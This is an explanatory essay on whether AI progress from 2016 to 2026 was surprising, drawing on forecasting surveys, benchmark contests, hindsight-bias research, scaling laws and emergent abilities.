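# Is recent AI progress surprising, and what does the answer mean for the risks of AI agents?

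## What "surprising" and "hype" mean in this dispute

AI improved quickly between 2016 and the end of 2026, and people who follow the field disagree about whether that should have surprised anyone. Some say progress followed trends that were visible years ahead. Others say the progress is minor or that companies exaggerate it, and still others say nearly everyone expected too little. By late 2026 the disagreement had become political, because people on every side were using their answers to argue about how dangerous AI systems are and whether governments should regulate them.

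Amber Sinha's *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (September 2026) traced that autumn's round of argument to two events. One was a security incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other was the public resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, a rival company, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over the public debate about AI at least once a year since 2023.

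Much of the worry is about AI agents. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands). An agent asked to fix a faulty program will open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again, and it may repeat this for hours with nobody watching each step.

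Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to measure what AI systems can do. A benchmark is saturated when top scores leave no room to improve. Another measure, the time horizon, comes up throughout the dispute. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The best-known time horizon figures come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

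A forecast is a statement of what will happen and by when. A good one is specific enough that no one can dispute afterwards whether it came true.

### Surprising to whom?

A result can only surprise someone who expected something else, so the claim that AI progress is surprising is incomplete unless the speaker says whose expectations it differed from. People in this dispute use three different baselines and often do not say which.

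The most exact baseline for surprise is a stated probability. Dan Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical questions) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A system did so in July 2025, which was a large surprise relative to that forecast.

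Another baseline is trend extrapolation, which assumes that the past rate of change will continue. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, says the people who forecast AI capabilities well did it "simply by taking log-linear graphs seriously even if they sound sci-fi". Each step up the vertical axis of a log-linear graph multiplies the value by a fixed amount, so steady doubling appears as a straight line that forecasters can extend. Nardo adds that the same people did much worse on politics and culture, where they had no line to extend. By this baseline, a startling headline may not be surprising. In July 2026, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reported startup founders' accounts of AI systems making large profits on prediction markets, and remarked that the "extending-lines-on-graphs community" had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters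 in 2026 or 2027.

Whether progress is surprising depends on which trend it is compared with. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported that METR's time horizon had doubled about every 210 days over the longer record, about every 185 days in 2024 and about every 135 days in 2025. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year at the long-run pace and 6.5 at the 2025 pace, so progress was well above the long-run trend. But Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for much faster growth, perhaps to a 50% horizon of eight hours by that August, and compared with that expectation the same data were mildly disappointing. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in choosing between trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth seen since 2024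 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old pace and the new one. The faster growth continued, and those forecasts were too low.

Most people have an informal expectation rather than a probability or a graph. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reconstructs the one that academic computer scientists shared around 2006: an AI takeover was science fiction, and the time to panic would come when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major problems in mathematics. People can abandon such expectations very quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025 and said they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind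 as a programmer. His surprise was real and informative, but nobody can quantify it.

### Putting a number on surprise

If a forecaster stated probabilities in advance, we can measure how surprising the outcome was by its surprisal, which is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Surprisal is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of one bit.

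For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance in January that an AI system will pass a certain engineering exam by December. If one passes, the surprisal is log₂(1/0.10), or 3.3 bits, slightly more than for tossing three heads in a row. If none passes, it is log₂(1/0.90), or 0.15 bits. For a colleague who had given 60%, the surprisal of a pass would be 0.7 bits. The superforecasters' 2.3% gives 5.4 bits.

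A high surprisal does not show that the forecaster was bad at the job, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur, distinguishes a careless forecaster from an unlucky one. Suppose our forecaster makes ten separate predictions at 10% each. On average, one should come true, and the total surprisal should be about 4.7 bits. If four come true, the total is 14.2 bits, and bad luck starts to look like a poor explanation.

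Even this test is weaker for AI than it appears, because predictions about AI are seldom independent. If models in general improve faster than a forecaster assumed, they will exceed the forecaster's predictions in mathematics, programming and science together. Ten misses may all come from one wrong assumption about the speed of progress rather than ten independent mistakes.

### What counts as hype

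Hype means claims about AI that go beyond the evidence, and people who use the word often attribute the exaggeration to commercial motives. Claims about a technology can be hype even while the technology is improving.

Roberto Pieraccini (2026) recalls in *The AI Illusion* that he and many others in the field believed in the 1990s that natural spoken conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they went on saying so for decades. A list of Bill Gates's public predictions, compiled in 2005, gives various dates from 2002 to 2015 by which speech recognition would become mainstream. Companies raised money on these expectations, but by Pieraccini's account, meeting them took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. So the claims were hype when people made them, even though much of what they described eventually arrived.

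A charge of hype can therefore mean either that the thing will not happen or that it will happen later than the seller says. In the second case, the size of the delay matters a good deal, because an error of a year calls for a very different response from a regulator than an error of a generation. Todd compared the statements of AI company leaders with what happened over the following 18 months, and found that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

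### Three questions and five positions

Much of the quarrel comes from running three questions together. Did people expect the result? Is it real? Does it matter outside the test?

Each question needs different evidence. Old forecasts show whether a result was expected. To establish whether it is real, one has to check whether the system did what its makers say, without hidden help, and whether outsiders can confirm it. Evidence of whether it matters has to come from outside the laboratory, from offices, accounts and accident reports. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind by comparing time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Benchmark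 scores can be genuine despite a gap that wide, but the gap bears on how useful they are as a measure of practical work.

People who lose the argument on one question can switch to another, and Aaronson accuses sceptics of doing roughly this. If we keep the questions separate, the main positions are as follows.

- Progress is on trend and worrying. People expected it, it is real, and it matters enormously: in the account of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees AI on pace for very rapid progress, thinks a takeover possible within six to 12 months, and calls for a pause.
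- Progress is real but nothing new. Lee Vinsel's newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, comes close to this in describing the way people take up generative AI as the most normal imaginable, "boring even", though that is a remark about adoption and leaves open what the systems can do.
- The capability is hype. Here the answer to "is it real?" is no, or not as far as anyone outside the company can tell.
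- The capability is real but its effects will be slow. This is the normal-technology view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that familiar means can govern it.
- Almost everyone underestimated it. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public were furthest below the mark, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that mostly only company leaders erred on the high side.

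People who hold the first two positions on this list agree that nothing surprising has happened, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Both groups can be consistent, because a result that matches a forecast gives no one a reason to change the forecast or how they felt about it. Someone who concluded years ago that the trend leads to machines nobody can control will find each on-schedule result alarming, while someone who saw the same trend as one more wave of office software will find it dull. So "this was predictable" isn't reassuring by itself, and anyone who offers it as reassurance still has to say where the trend goes next.

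The hype charge rests partly on motive. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had argued that Anthropic was giving up a great deal of revenue by withholding its Mythos model as too risky. *against credulous ai hype*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Wiblin never considers that Anthropic might be building excitement for a model that was not ready to release. The suspicion is fair, because a seller's interest is a good reason to discount the seller's claims, but it cannot show that the claims are false. While a model stays private, outsiders have little to test either way. Sinha extends the charge to warnings about AI, and sees both panic about rogue machines and utopian promises as products of bad metaphors. That may be true of the language, but it does not tell us what the systems did.

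Both critics and admirers confuse the view that AI is a normal technology with the charge that AI is hype. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not belittle AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, and warn readers who accepted the thesis because a new OpenAI model disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. Narayanan also puts a condition on the view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he calls the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Nathan Lambert, who regards AI as the start of a revolution that could take a century, argues in *When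 will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) that its effects on everyday life are slow, and that in September 2026 it was still "a rounding error" in most people's lives.

Williams leans towards the sceptics but concedes more than most of them. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will progress, and don't refute the claim that it is heading in the direction the alarmed describe. None of those arguments is decisive, so a sceptic has to accept that the alarmed might be right about speed too.

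### Why memory cannot settle it

People would be unreliable judges of whether AI progress surprised them because of hindsight bias, which psychologists have known about since the 1970s. Once people know an outcome, they tend to believe they had expected it.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group read the passage without being told the outcome. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were told something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

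Students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In all 24, students who had read an outcome rated it more probable than those who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students with no ending rated the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 4.28, while those who read of a British victory rated it at 5.78. The same thing could easily happen with AI. After the gold medal, people may see the rising graphs as the important evidence and overlook the reasons for doubt, which were just as visible beforehand.

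Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending. The gap barely shrank, to 9.2 points.

A companion study is even closer to the AI dispute, because in it people misremembered their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) had students write down probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as whether Nixon would meet Mao. Later they asked the students, without warning, to recall those numbers. About three-quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a rough line through the typical answers. By that line, a student who had given 10% to something that then seemed to happen would recall having given it about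 58%, which lowers the surprise from 3.3 bits to 0.8.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was a 2021 study with 890 participants that found a medium-sized effect, and the failures are from 2024 and 2025. These results are a reason not to rely much on the exact figures from 1975, but the case for distrusting memory does not depend on those figures being exact.

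A chapter on hindsight that the CIA (1999) published for its analysts reports that people who had heard about the bias and tried to correct for it could not. The chapter offers a useful exercise, which is to ask whether the opposite outcome would have been a surprise. Someone who now calls the progress of 2026 predictable might ask what they would have said if the models had stalled that spring. If they would have called a stall predictable too, they had not forecast the progress.

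The bias always makes events seem less surprising than they were, so it favors everyone who says they saw this coming, whether they are alarmed or bored. People who say that almost everyone underestimated AI are tempted instead to collect the forecasts that failed and forget the others. Counting every forecast that people wrote down beforehand, with a date, a probability and an agreed test, protects against both errors.

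## Forecasts made from 2016 to 2022 and how they turned out

Between 2016 and 2022, four projects collected dated forecasts about AI that were detailed enough for others to check later. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran a tournament on AI progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, and experts chosen for their knowledge of a subject. The claim that AI progress surprised everyone fits some of these records much better than others.

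### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 responded. The questions covered 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school essay and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. Respondents also estimated when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance within 45 years.

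A smaller group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their answer came to 122 years, though it should have been about the same as the answer about tasks, since jobs consist of tasks.

In the Asterisk article *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander takes this gap as a sign that many respondents had no settled view and came up with a number on the spot. Yet when he graded the 32 milestones in 2023, the researchers seemed to have done very well. Their forecasts were too early on six and too late on six, and only one result, AI's failure to master Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% interval. They had predicted that AI would manage the high-school history essay in 2023, the year in which Alexander judged that it did.

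That hit is less exact than it looks, because the forecast date depends on how respondents were asked. Some said how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached, while others gave the chance of reaching it within a fixed number of years. The answers often conflicted. For a top-forty song, the typical answer to the first question was ten years, but people asked for the chance within ten years typically said 27.5%. Alexander's 2023 matches only the answers given in years, while the 2017 paper averages both kinds and puts the essay in 2026.

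Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, tested the same forecasts with a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers' forecasts scored 0.21. By Levermore's count, AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and the researchers' probabilities implied about nine.

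So they had the overall pace about right. They also seem to have known something about which tasks would come first, because their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their dates among the milestones. But a forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would be reached, and gave each a 31% chance, would have done just as well, scoring 0.21.

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey from June to August 2022. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all the questions were identical to those in 2016. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence barely changed, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059.

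This time the near-term forecasts failed badly. When Alexander graded them, AI had reached nine milestones, all earlier than the researchers' median dates, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% interval. Some had been reached before the survey began. The poker program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the respondents put that milestone in 2027. AI Impacts had kept such items to make the surveys comparable, and they may have confused people. ChatGPT is a fairer test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges credited it with five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

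Alexander suggests that nearly the same survey did well in 2016 and badly in 2022 because respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, rather than a date. Suppose researchers always say that a moderately hard problem is six years away. If AI solves it in 2023, the 2016 forecast will be off by one year and the 2022 forecast by five, although both followed the same rule. The data partly support this. The rule would have made the forecast dates six years later in the second survey, and the median milestone's date was three years later. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel owed part of its success to luck.

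At least one forecast moved earlier rather than later. In a related 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, at least 15 years earlier than the 2016 panel had predicted.

Forecasts changed most after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, compared with 2060 (the paper's corrected figure) in the survey a year earlier. The date had moved by only one year in the previous six years. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 repeated milestones, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. The respondents still expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top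 mathematics journals, and 27 to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward.

The wording of the question still affected forecasts as much as new evidence did. Respondents asked to name a year put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The surveys are poor evidence for any particular date, but they are good evidence that researchers' expectations moved sharply between 2022 and 2023.

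### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Steinhardt's questions left much less room for interpretation. In August 2021 he asked forecasters on Hypermind, a site that pays for accurate predictions, to predict the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, some at professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos. The fourth benchmark measures robustness, meaning how often a system still classifies pictures correctly after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

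| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Robustness (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

About one in ten outcomes should fall outside a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals, but two of these four did. Robustness, the closest of the four benchmarks to a safety property, was the only one on which AI fell short of the forecast. The forecasters therefore underestimated what AI systems could do and overestimated how well they would resist attack.

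The MATH result was the most surprising. The best score in 2021 had been 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Within one year, AI was about three years ahead of their forecasts. Nearly the whole jump came from one Google model, Minerva, whose results appeared on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited another day, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. A yearly snapshot can therefore depend heavily on one release, though the forecasters were still wrong to think any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

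Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Samotsvety faced neither of two problems that may have affected the Hypermind forecasts. Hypermind's prizes worked out at about $20 per person per question, so its forecasters may not have tried very hard, and its software limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions.

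*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' forecasts for the following year, when the best scores reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In Steinhardt's own forecasts, published in July 2022, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did marginally better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, and the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out publicly that combining two existing techniques should give about 74%.

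As Steinhardt says himself, two results are too few to establish anyone's skill, but they show that a careful person could have made sound forecasts in the summer of 2022. Later summaries make this easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the contest as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, but also lists Metaculus and Steinhardt as the best calibrated. The worst misses came in 2022 and the good calibration in 2023.

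### The Metaculus tournament

The charitable foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus in 2019 to collect forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that over all the questions together, the crowd had not leaned towards predicting too much or too little progress.

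Two errors cancelled out in the average. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, but overestimated the number of research papers and computing indicators such as how much calculation a dollar of hardware would buy. Its forecasts for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, though the difference could be due to chance.

Prieto doubts that this shows AI doing better on tests than in the world, because several of the other indicators had little to do with AI. One measured the computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another, the number of new papers over six months, may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

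The crowd was not very accurate either. It scored 0.70 on a logarithmic scale, compared with the site's average of 2.17 for questions of this type. A forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero on this scale, and about 30% of the tournament forecasts scored below that.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest of the four exercises ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and domain experts and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The exercise included 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

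By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three concerned language models' scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages, and the fourth concerned the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal. The table adds the surprisal of each outcome.

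| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprisal | Domain experts | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

The Olympiad forecasts are an example of how to compare forecasters using such numbers. The experts gave the outcome a probability of 8.6%, about 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI should therefore favour the experts by about 3.7 to 1 after the result. This is moderate evidence that the experts had a more accurate view of AI than the superforecasters, but it doesn't show that their view was good, since they also gave the outcome less than a 10% chance.

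The experts did better on all four questions. The strength of the evidence in their favour lies somewhere between the ratios for the individual questions, which range from 2.2 to 3.7, and the product of all four, which is about 65. If the questions were independent, the product would be the right figure and would nearly settle the matter. But three of the questions measure language models and two concern mathematics, so the misses may well share one cause. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, all four questions together would provide little more evidence than one.

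The experts may also have heard about Minerva's results sooner than the superforecasters. In the first round of forecasting, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their having missed those results, which had appeared at about the time the first forecasts were due. They raised their estimates in the later round, but not by enough.

Over the full set of resolved questions, however, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the third percentile.

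Unlike AI, climate technology progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the specialists more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, so the results don't support a general rule of trusting specialists over generalists. The superforecasters' misses on AI also don't simply reflect a tendency to underrate new technology, because the same people overrated hydrogen and carbon capture.

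### Did the progress surprise everyone?

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded in 2023 that language models had surprised machine learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people. Its evidence was the forecasting failures in Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 survey, along with statements by prominent researchers. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, for example, had once thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and he said the progress had caught him completely off guard. Such admissions deserve some weight because hindsight bias makes people understate their surprise, but a list of them leaves out people who were not surprised.

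The written forecasts support a narrower conclusion, that most forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve at mathematics and exam questions. Superforecasters underestimated it more than AI experts did. But the Metaculus crowd's and Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were close, and the 2016 researchers were about right on the overall pace. The experts gave the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance, close to even odds, so it was not very surprising.

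The persuasion tournament also found that individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not outperform trend extrapolation. People who say that progress simply followed the trend can cite these results.

This result reflects poorly on the forecasters, but it is limited evidence about AI because the comparison covers all 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the mechanical rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule can do well on average for these reasons and still miss a sudden jump in a benchmark score.

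It was also unclear in 2021 which trend to extend. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark that year, reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and said that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Anyone who extended that trend would have underestimated the 2022 result as badly as the Hypermind forecasters did.

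### What the errors had in common

Whether forecasts were too low or too high varied by subject. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the 2016 forecasts in writing text and computer code, and slower in games and robotics. Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated progress on mathematics and exam questions and overestimated it on robustness. Participants in the persuasion tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated it on machinery that someone has to build and pay for. Forecasters seem to have underestimated what a larger and better-trained language model could do, and overestimated progress that depended on physical equipment. Angry Birds is an exception, since it needs no such equipment.

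Part of the explanation may be that benchmark scores rise for several reasons at once. Steinhardt estimated that scores on MATH rose about 18 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. He attributed roughly eight points to training a model on its own worked solutions, five to a larger model, four to a better balance between model size and training data, and two to more data, less one point for having fewer mathematical texts to train on. These are guesses, but they show how a forecaster could judge each improvement sensibly and still predict too small a gain by omitting one. Steinhardt himself had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data.

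Forecasters also underestimated spending on training. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, both groups in the persuasion tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The blog's own forecast was that the figure would pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who looked up the details noted that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion. The Metaculus crowd, by contrast, had expected too much from computing hardware. Forecasters could make both errors because a company can train a much larger model on ordinary hardware by buying enough of it.

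Forecasters were also overconfident, whether they expected too much progress or too little. When the Metaculus crowd expected too much, the result usually fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast rather than between the 10th and the 50th. Its confidence was hard to justify on longer-term questions. After the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the crowd brought its date for one version of general AI forward by about 20 years, then pushed it back by about 15 for no reason that Alexander could find, and then brought it forward again in 2022.

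Overconfidence calls for wider ranges rather than earlier dates. If the researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected every milestone in two-thirds of the time they gave, their Brier score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% to every question.

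## Scaling laws, sudden abilities and the first charges of hype, 2020 to 2023

Forecasters missed the 2022 jump in scores on the MATH test, but by then researchers could already predict quite precisely how well a language model would guess the next word of a text. Those guesses improve smoothly as models grow, but scores on a particular task can stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise sharply. People who follow task scores are therefore often surprised by progress that looks predictable to those who follow the error in next-word guesses.

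### The formula

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the same surprisal used to score forecasters, but with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. When a model had enough data and training time, its loss depended on its size in a simple way:

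L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a constant of about 88 trillion. The constant has no meaning of its own, because it depends on how one splits text into tokens. The exponent, 0.076, matters more because it sets how fast the loss falls as N grows. Similar formulas hold for the amount of training data (exponent 0.095) and computing power (exponent 0.050).

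Because these exponents are so small, the loss falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the number of parameters lowers it by 5%. By the formula, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has a loss of 2.3, which means it typically gives the right token a probability of 10%. A model ten times larger has a loss of 1.9 and typically gives the right token a probability of 14%. To halve the loss, a developer would need about a million times as much computing power, even if they used it in the best way.

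Some of these trends held while the scale grew more than ten-million-fold, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of them bending at the largest scales. They still expected the loss to level off before it reached zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used such a law to forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its prediction error. The formula was L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is computing power, a and b are constants, and c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss was very close to it. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or computing power, so outsiders could not check the forecast or make a similar one.

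The small models in that exercise used the same training methods as GPT-4. A scaling law describes what happens when a developer uses the same methods at a larger scale. It doesn't cover a change of method or of pace, such as the much faster fall in OpenAI's loss that METR calculated for 2026.

### Predictable on average

A developer can't tell from a falling loss what the model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the problem to weather, which is harder to predict for a given day than for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average error over all text changes slowly.

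Their clearest example is arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than six billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than six billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing would score 25%. The full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. A third example, from Google models that write programs, is weaker. The share of programs that worked rose from 6% to 13% as the model doubled in size, a sharp change after very slow growth, but most of the programs still failed.

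A language model can also have abilities that no one knows about. It accepts any text as input, so its makers discover an ability only when someone types something that requires it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic thought that predictable loss leads companies to build larger models quickly, because it makes the investment less risky, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to know what those models will do once people use them. Adding three-digit numbers is harmless, but a dangerous ability might also be absent from the small models that developers can test cheaply and present in the large one they release.

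GPT-4 provided a partial test. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The predictions were good, but they left out the 15 hardest problems, which small models solve too rarely for anyone to estimate their success rates. So the method worked for abilities that small models already had to some degree. OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on a task from a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse. Earlier models had scored worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict."

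### Are the jumps real?

These jumps became known as emergent abilities after Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

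One of their cases shows how easily people can mistake a model's failure for a permanent limit. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training task might be the cause, and proposed building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing without that redesign, after training with about eight times GPT-3's computing power.

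Techniques can be emergent too. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped with mathematical word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Someone who tried it on a small model would have concluded that it didn't work.

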